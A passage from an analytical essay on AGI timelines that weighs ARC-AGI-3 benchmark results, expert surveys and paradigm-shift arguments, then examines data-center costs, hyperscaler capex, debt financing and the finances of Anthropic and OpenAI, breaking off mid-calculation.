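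Chollet responded that harnesses containing knowledge of the test are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair. An experiment at Duke University supports this distinction. Researchers built a harness around some of the public games, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the improvement came from strategies the researchers had supplied, which didn't transfer.

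GPT-6 Astra's improvement looks different. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. The same model could work out the games when it kept information between moves, so most of its failures in the standard harness seem to have come from losing that information. People also rely on memory, though they don't need special software for this, and it would be odd to judge a model without the memory its customers can use.

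ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using OpenAI's harness at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this effective human parity on the benchmark in a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

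Astra needed less experience than a person to learn the games, but it cost much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. That is more than 20 times what ARC Prize paid people, which was about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it held to this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a simple format, while real work is messy and open-ended. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. ARC Prize says it aims to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so it needs a new test each time AI closes the gap measured by the last one, though this may look like changing the standard whenever AI meets it. The drawback is that no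 score on a current test can refute someone who thinks the important gap is one the test doesn't measure.

There is also some doubt about how unfamiliar the games were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. OpenAI released Astra even later, so the same doubt applies to it. However, ARC Prize deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, so simple memorization is an unlikely explanation.

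The more important limitation is that the learning doesn't have to last. A player needs to remember a game's rules only until the game ends, and nobody tests the player again a month later. Astra's result is strong evidence that current systems can learn an unfamiliar task from about as much experience as a human needs, at least when the task is small and self-contained, but it isn't evidence of continual learning.

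### Research as a harder case

The "frozen skills" essay claimed that a system that can't adapt from a little data can't do research as people do, and that language models had not produced one correct new idea in any academic field. OpenAI now says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. If that proof is sound, the second claim no longer holds, though a narrower version might still hold for fields where a new idea is harder to check than a proof.

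Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers the agents produced. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

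This fits the view that current systems are better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth finding. But two papers are a very small sample, and the judges already had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. The models are also old for this field. Alberto gives Opus 4.8's ARC-AGI-3 score as 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness. If ability on such games is related to open-ended research, someone should repeat the experiment with a newer model.

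### What surveys of experts found

Critics often cite a survey for the AAAI report in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a judgment of large language models, but the question covered current approaches in general. The question was also only about scaling up, so a researcher who expected larger models to succeed with one modest addition, such as better memory, could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

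One of the report's organizers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told Live Science that current approaches train huge circuits that pass information in one direction. He thinks these circuits have gaps because they represent many concepts only piecemeal, like an enormous lookup table. He says those gaps are why ordinary people can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of respondents worked in academia and 53% in North America, so they were not a cross-section of everyone who builds AI. Academics may be less swayed by commercial hopes, but they may also know less about unreleased models. The findings are also old, since the panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Some respondents saw the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it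 in August 2025.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent survey, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), though combining medians this way is only an approximation.

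This is consistent with the 76%, because someone can expect AGI by 2050 and think it will require new methods. It predates the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Expert opinion is a reason to doubt that AGI is certain to arrive soon, but it doesn't establish what current methods can learn.

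### Whether a new paradigm could arrive soon

Suppose the critics are right and AGI needs a breakthrough as large as the transformer. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replies that this wouldn't put AGI safely in the distant future. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. One formula that matches his figures is

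**P(new paradigm within x years) = x / (T + x)**

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. It also assumes that the next major advance will be the right one. If AGI needed two independent advances of this size, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then would be about 6%.

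Alexander also thinks a new method would spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centers now exist. His view is plausible for methods that run well on today's chips and learn from data that developers already have. It is less convincing for world models. The publication Transformer reports that these models need data such as first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so scarce that startups pay people to film themselves doing laundry. The chief executive of one such startup compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

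Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Someone who accepts this can believe both that current methods will fail and that AGI may come soon. Alexander can therefore dispute the step from "LLMs can't do it" to "AGI is far away" without defending current methods.

### The compound infeasibility argument

Solomon Shalom Lijo takes up the dispute over the theorem on learning human behaviour in a self-published 2026 preprint. He accepts that no single obstacle rules out AGI, but argues that four of them together prevent current methods from reaching it in single-digit years:

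- the energy and computation that AI needs
- the long development and shared culture through which people learn
- the ability to generalize from cause and effect in a physical world
- the lack of a specification for what it would mean to exceed human general intelligence

Lijo's central claim is that easing one obstacle makes at least one other worse. For instance, a developer might make up for a system's lack of childhood experience with huge amounts of simulated practice, which would use more energy. But some solutions would ease several obstacles at once. A system that learned from a hundredth as much data would usually also need less computation and energy, and would depend less on scarce recordings of human life. Lijo has to rule out such solutions for his compound argument to work.

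To his credit, Lijo names three results that would refute him: a threshold for learning from few examples, a threshold for transferring skills without retraining, and a breakthrough in both specifying and achieving greater-than-human intelligence. The abstract gives no numbers for the two thresholds, so nobody can tell whether a system has met them. Astra would meet a modest version of both, because on ARC-AGI-3 it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed, with its weights fixed. Lijo could fairly answer that learning a small game is much easier than learning a profession, but he would then have to say which tasks count.

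Lijo's remaining condition is stricter than AGI requires, because a system that matched people across nearly all cognitive work would be an AGI even if nobody could specify what exceeding them meant. He also cites the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when every leading model scored below 1%, as evidence for his case, but within six months the benchmark had become evidence against it.

### A test of lasting learning

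A fair test would measure whether a system can learn skills during use and keep them, with about as much practice as a person needs. The tasks would be designed after the system's training. The designers might invent fifty small jobs, such as keeping accounts under a fictional country's tax rules or writing programs in a new language. People and AI systems would get the same number of practice attempts. A month after practicing each job, and after learning the others in the meantime, both would be tested on new versions of it.

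Developers couldn't retrain the model during that month, but the model could save notes or adjust its own weights, as long as it used general features available to every customer. If notes work as well as changing weights, the critics' distinction between the two won't matter for this kind of work. A copy of the model that hasn't practiced should take the same final test. If it does as well as the one that practiced, the skill came from the original training.

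One reasonable threshold is matching the median person on 80% of the jobs. If a system built with current methods passed, it would refute the claim that these methods can't support continual learning, at least for jobs of this size. The claim would gain real support if the best systems made little progress towards the threshold over two years while training compute at least doubled each year.

A robotics benchmark from November 2026 already has some of these features. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes how nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Each had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing unfamiliar scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), came first with 71 points out of 100. It got full marks for playing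 a toy piano, but no model put any laundry into the washing machine. To measure how much the models learned from practice, the testers would have to compare these scores with those of copies that had none. They would also have to retest the same models weeks later to see whether the learning lasts.

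## What continued growth in computing power costs

The tests for a technical limit assume that training compute keeps at least doubling every year. The capital claim is that nobody will keep paying for this growth. How plausible that is depends on what compute costs and where the buyers get their money.

### The cost of one gigawatt

The industry measures data centers by the electric power their computers can draw. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion.

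Epoch AI models the cost of a US data center full of Nvidia's GB200 servers. To compare upfront costs such as buildings with yearly costs such as electricity, it spreads the price of each asset over the asset's lifetime and adds a return for investors. The total comes to about $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that and electricity for only about 7%, or roughly $590 million at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data center can't run without a power connection, but doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of owning and running it by only about 7%.

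Judging by these annual figures, the $38 billion divides into very roughly $24 billion for servers and networking and $14 billion for everything else. The brokerage Bernstein gets a similar split. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the cost, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers, and 4% each for backup power and cooling.

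Epoch estimates that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Its share of the price buyers pay is smaller, because the chip designer adds a profit margin.

### How quickly the chips lose value

The annual cost depends heavily on how long the computing equipment stays useful. In Epoch's model, the cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

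The hyperscalers, which own the largest data centers, assume in their accounts that equipment lasts five to six years, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). Some investors, including Michael Burry, have argued that assuming shorter lives would sharply reduce reported profits. A company that spreads the cost of $24 billion of equipment evenly over six years deducts $4 billion a year from its profits, but over three years it deducts $8 billion a year. FactSet thinks market prices support the longer lives for now, since Nvidia chips released three to six years ago still rent and resell well. But it attributes this partly to the present shortage of compute. If demand weakened, old chips could lose their value when their owners most needed the income.

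Short-lived assets also make spending harder to wind down. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex) in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. A company with $500 billion of servers that last five years has to replace $100 billion of them every year. The new servers will be faster, so replacing the old ones adds some computing power, but the company has to spend that $100 billion before it can expand further.

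### The headroom argument

Frontier developers have been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures the world's AI chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably more than a million, together 15–20% of those running. Including xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the leading developers probably used less than half of the running capacity. The rest did other work, such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see.

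OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two developers kept up that pace, their share of the world's compute would grow by a third each year:

**share after t years = starting share × (4/3)ᵗ**

Starting from 20%, the developers' share of the world's computing power doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. Once it reaches 100%, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. They have not slowed down yet. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

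Once the headroom is gone, developers can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the amount the industry installs annually also quadruples every year. Compute per dollar on AI chips has historically risen about 30% a year, so capex would have to grow about 3.1 times a year (4/1.3). Compute per dollar may have risen faster in 2025, when hyperscaler capex rose 70% and newly installed compute grew to 2.7 times the previous year's amount. That implies a gain of about 60%, and at that rate capex would have to grow 2.5 times a year. Epoch says only that capex would have to more than double.

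Epoch starts from about $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027. The table projects that spending at two growth rates and compares it with world output, held constant at about $120 trillion.

| Year | Capex, doubling yearly | Share of world output | Capex, growing 2.5× yearly | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 0.8% | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 1.7% | $2.5 trillion | 2.1% |
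| 2029 | $4 trillion | 3.3% | $6.3 trillion | 5.2% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 6.7% | $15.6 trillion | 13% |
| 2031 | $16 trillion | 13% | $39 trillion | 33% |

The world now invests roughly a quarter of its output, including spending on houses, roads and factories. AI alone would need more than that by 2031 on the faster path and by 2032 on the slower one. Ordinary economic growth would hardly help. Even if world output grew 10% a year from 2027, doubling capex would still take 9% of it in 2031. Epoch concludes that capex can keep growing this way only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

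This argument is about how fast progress continues, and Epoch says there is no reason to expect it to halt. Companies that stopped increasing their capital spending would still add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models on a fixed amount of compute. The doubling becomes necessary only when the headroom runs out, around the end of 2030 in Epoch's example. That would happen sooner if four or five developers were all growing this fast, or if the world's stock stopped tripling.

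### Cash flow falls behind

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so most of the $38 billion has to come from the hyperscalers. Until recently they paid out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it buys new assets. The cash left after capex is free cash flow, which companies can use for dividends, share buybacks or savings.

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter depending on the starting date used for the fit. Oracle had already passed that point. Amazon would reach it in mid-2026, Alphabet and Meta during 2027, and Microsoft in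 2028.

The crossover came on schedule. The table covers the third quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese news report on the results. Amazon's capex comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
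| Amazon | $42.3 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | – | – | +$18.6 billion |

Together, the four companies spent about $26 billion more than their businesses brought in. The total excludes Oracle, whose financial year runs differently, but including it would almost certainly widen the gap. Oracle's capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in its last financial year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

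A single quarter's results can be misleading. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), but the four companies would still have been about $21 billion short without it. Amazon may also have bought some equipment early. ZeroHedge's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026) calculates that the company's plan for the year leaves only about $48 billion to spend in the fourth quarter, when holiday sales bring in the most cash. The combined total could therefore turn positive again for a while.

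Over the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) still reported negative free cash flow of −$42.4 billion, despite operating cash flow of $168.3 billion. Free cash flow for the twelve months to June was −$7.6 billion. According to 王, the rating agency S&P expects six companies, these five and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

The hyperscalers have remained profitable. If a company pays $30 billion for servers that last six years, its cash falls by $30 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $5 billion a year. Alphabet could therefore report a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter that it ran short of cash. Its shares still fell more than 12% in a day, and according to Finance.ua, the big technology companies lost a total of nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their results.

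### Bonds, shares and leases

A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings or outside money to keep expanding. FactSet reports that new debt paid for 9% of the five hyperscalers' capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. By then they together owed about $700 billion. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, and ZeroHedge puts Amazon's new long-term debt at $48.1 billion.

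Alphabet has also gone back to selling shares. In June it arranged to raise $84.75 billion, which FactSet calls the largest such transaction by a listed company. Nearly half of that is mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, but that still leaves Alphabet with more cash for data centers. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its last financial year and plans to raise about $40 billion more in this one. According to Finance.ua, Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

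Leases are harder to see because they don't appear as debt on a hyperscaler's balance sheet until they begin. A hyperscaler can promise to rent a data center for many years while another company borrows the money to build it. FactSet counts about $820 billion of such commitments across the five companies. Oracle's run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capex for the year. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). FactSet's total and Alphabet's may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

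Suppliers have also begun to guarantee their customers' debts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers for Anthropic. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the chips doesn't cover the loss, Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, must make up most of the shortfall. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the part without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last.

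Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, while The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in building data centers. Epoch has better evidence, since Anthropic's backers arranged much of this financing before its revenue rose sharply. But the guarantees are less safe than they look, because if demand for AI fell, Broadcom would have to pay for old equipment while losing sales of new equipment.

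Some hyperscalers can borrow much more than others. Four of the five owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, according to FactSet, and Alphabet ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to last seven years at the third quarter's rate of outflow. Oracle is much closer to its limit. In July, S&P cut its rating to one notch above speculative grade, where many investors won't lend. Expansión's *La IA no es un negocio rentable* (2026) reports that S&P has also changed its outlook for Meta from stable to negative because of doubts about the return on Meta's spending.

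These reserves are large enough for a few more years of moderate growth, but fall far short of what the headroom argument requires. If capex doubled from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2 trillion in 2028, the increase alone would exceed all the debt the five companies had in mid-2026.

### If spending levels off

Stock-market analysts expect far less growth than this doubling. In their average forecasts, charted in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, capex rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays flat until 2030.

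The table shows how this would affect the world's AI compute, assuming that compute grows in line with hyperscaler capex, each dollar buys 30% more of it every year, and nobody retires old chips. The first row uses Epoch's estimate that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, and the other rows follow from the forecasts.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Growth in the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
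| 2025 | $416 billion | 3× |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.6× |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.8× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.5× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.5× |

Compute would keep growing, but half as fast as in 2025. If each dollar bought 60% more compute every year, as seems to have happened in 2025, annual growth would still slow to about 1.75 times by 2029. Rising memory prices reduce the compute each dollar buys, because they add to capex without adding compute.

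With a levelling off, developers would also run out of headroom much earlier. Two developers that had 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and kept quadrupling their compute would have 57% by the end of 2027, and would need more than exists during 2028. On these forecasts, the slowdown that Epoch's example puts around 2030 would come about two years sooner.

The forecasts may well be too low. In January, analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capex for 2026, and by July they expected about $730 billion, according to The Next Web. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, still expects a significant increase in 2027, and 王 cites an industry estimate of $1.3 trillion for that year. The forecasts may be flat after 2027 partly because companies have said little about those years. But for the world's compute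 to keep tripling, capex would have to keep growing at roughly its recent rate, and it would fall short of that even if the forecasts are 20% or 30% too low.

### Why larger projects take longer

Compute growth might slow even if investors were willing to pay. Epoch AI argued in an earlier essay that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the gap between planning a project and putting its product into use. Small developers can rent chips within days, but a very large one may have to wait for its suppliers to build a factory.

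| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

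Long projects slow growth because investors want to see a return before they pay for the next stage. An investor who financed a thousandfold expansion all at once could lose hundreds of billions of dollars if the returns disappointed. Investors risk less by paying for a tenfold expansion, seeing how well the product sells, and then deciding about the next one. Three tenfold stages would multiply compute by a thousand in three years if each took one year, but would need six years if they took one, two and three years. Epoch estimates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar stock of compute at a single developer from about 2030 to about 2035.

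Epoch admits that the effect could be smaller. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical. Investors might also learn to predict returns from test results without waiting for sales.

So far, investors have been less patient than the argument assumes. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and lenders paid for data centers before construction had started. Oracle has signed leases that begin as late as its 2029 financial year. These commitments show that investors will sometimes finance the next stage before they have seen the results of the last. But Anthropic's plan is only a sixth the size of the $300 billion stage at which Epoch expects the longest delays. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted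 with disbelief, according to Epoch.

### When a spending cut would count

The capital claim would gain strong support if hyperscalers cut their capex plans because they couldn't raise the money on acceptable terms, even though chips and sites with power were available. If chips and sites weren't available, the companies might have cut their plans only because there was nothing to buy.

One cut has already failed this test. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the plans that four companies announced in July and October.

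| Company | 2026 capex plan in July | 2026 capex plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion |

Microsoft lowered its plan because other companies were late delivering data-center capacity. A lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since Microsoft had the strongest free cash flow of the four. Amazon had the weakest but kept its plan unchanged. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

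The test should apply to the five hyperscalers together. Oracle could lose its investment-grade rating and cancel projects, but if Microsoft or Amazon took over those projects, AI developers would have as much compute as before. A reasonable threshold would be a cut of at least 10% in their combined plans for the coming year.

Companies that cut spending may not admit that they are short of money, so the debt market is a better place to look for the reason. Before a company made cuts for lack of money, lenders would probably demand higher interest or a bond sale would attract too few buyers. There is a faint sign of weaker demand for bonds, though buyers still offered Amazon far more than it asked for. They offered 3.2 times the amount it wanted in a March bond sale and 2.5 times in a later $25 billion sale, according to FactSet.

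A funding shortage would also be slow to show up in capex, because companies can't easily cancel chip orders or signed leases. New lease commitments would probably fall first, and capex might not follow for a year or more.

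## Whether AI developers can keep raising the money

Hyperscalers borrow to build data centers largely because AI developers have promised to rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to pay far more than they earn in a year. Whether they can depends on how fast their sales grow and whether investors will cover the shortfall in the meantime.

### The investor-revolt argument

*Finance and AI Timelines*, apparently written around April 2025, uses the valuations of AI companies to infer what investors expected from AI. Investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a startup that promised to sell nothing before it had built superintelligence, at $32 billion. The author reasons that if investors were valuing these companies for their chance of building AGI, OpenAI should have been four times as likely as Anthropic to build it, and nothing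 suggested that it was. But OpenAI did have by far the best-known consumer product. The author concludes that investors saw OpenAI as a possible next Alphabet or Meta and expected AI to be about as important as the search engine.

Investors in a product company eventually want profits, so the author expects a bear market to force developers away from research. Work on an AI that can do AI research would suffer most, because it earns nothing until it succeeds. Sales might one day pay for that research again, but they would bring in money more slowly than investors do.

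One commenter replied that investors had little power over OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had already defeated the board that tried to remove him. Anthropic's investors have even less formal power. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders collectively hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. Investors could therefore revolt only by refusing to put in more money, which hurts a company only if it needs the money.

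### How a developer's accounts work

A developer uses much of the same computing equipment to serve customers and to do research. The cost of serving customers rises with use, and revenue comes in at the same time, but the developer pays for research and training long before the resulting model earns anything. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Subtracting research, marketing and other running costs from gross profit gives the operating profit or loss.

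Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it has earned three times what it cost to train. But the developer spends $5 billion that year training a successor, and loses $2 billion overall. The developer can keep losing money even if every model pays for itself, as long as each one costs much more to train than the last. It could become profitable at once by ending its research, but only until customers left for a better model.

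Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) uses the prospectus to separate the two kinds of compute. The figures for free access and research are estimates.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
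| Compute for paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue left after serving customers | 12% | 85% |
| Revenue left after partner fees and marketing too | 2% | 66% |

Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but the real margin is uncertain. It runs its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how much of their cost it counts as serving customers. Demand also exceeded capacity, so few chips can have been idle. The margin might shrink once Anthropic has spare chips.

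Despite this margin, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, mainly because of its research spending. Cutting research compute by about 12% would have eliminated the loss. This supports one step of the investor-revolt argument, that research is the obvious place for a company in trouble to save money.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, and in June it still had about $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. A company can have positive cash flow despite an operating loss because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash.

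The headline net loss of $80.7 billion is even less informative about cash. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss.

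OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, according to internal documents obtained by The Information and reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Demand had exceeded OpenAI's forecasts, so it bought extra compute at short notice and at high prices.

### Anthropic's growth in 2026

The table combines figures from Anthropic's filings, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Sacra's *Anthropic* and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the half-year total and Anthropic's statement that each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 in the second quarter.

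| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.39 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to its filing, which matches Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions an additional $5 billion in computing costs, but this is apparently part of that total. Anthropic spent it on capacity rented on short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion from the second quarter, so these rentals could account for the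 whole increase.

The expensive rentals and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations pushed Anthropic back into an operating loss. Its adjusted operating income, which excludes such charges, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. The company expects to rent more short-term capacity.

The slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, matters more for whether AI developers can keep raising money. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand might be nearing saturation, and that if so, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the compute it has ordered. Mowshowitz instead attributed the slowdown to a run of less competitive models and expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter.

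October's run rate supports his view. It reached $81 billion at the end of the month, up $10 billion from the end of September. It had grown by only about $6 billion between July, when Sacra puts it at $65 billion, and the end of September. At October's growth rate, revenue would increase nearly fivefold in a year, but a single month is a poor basis for a forecast.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic prepared to sell its shares while investors were becoming nervous about AI. The Paypers (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, and buyers lowered their estimates to $1.2–1.3 trillion, with some considering $1.1 trillion.

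The sale went much better than those estimates suggested. Anthropic had aimed for $70 to $78 a share, but sold 980 million shares, about 19% more than it first offered, at $83 each. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar securities. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement at the same price added $26 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, the first day of trading.

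According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold 956 million of the shares and its founders sold the rest. The company therefore raised about $79 billion from the offering, or $105 billion including the placement, before fees. Anthropic keeps this money even if its share price falls, as SpaceX's did after its listing in June.

The new money covers only part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Its commitments to buy and lease computing capacity come to $895.4 billion, of which it expects to incur about $447.5 billion before December 2030. Here is a rough estimate of what it needs to earn by then:

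1. Add the June cash balance to the proceeds of the listing and the placement, which gives about $237 billion.
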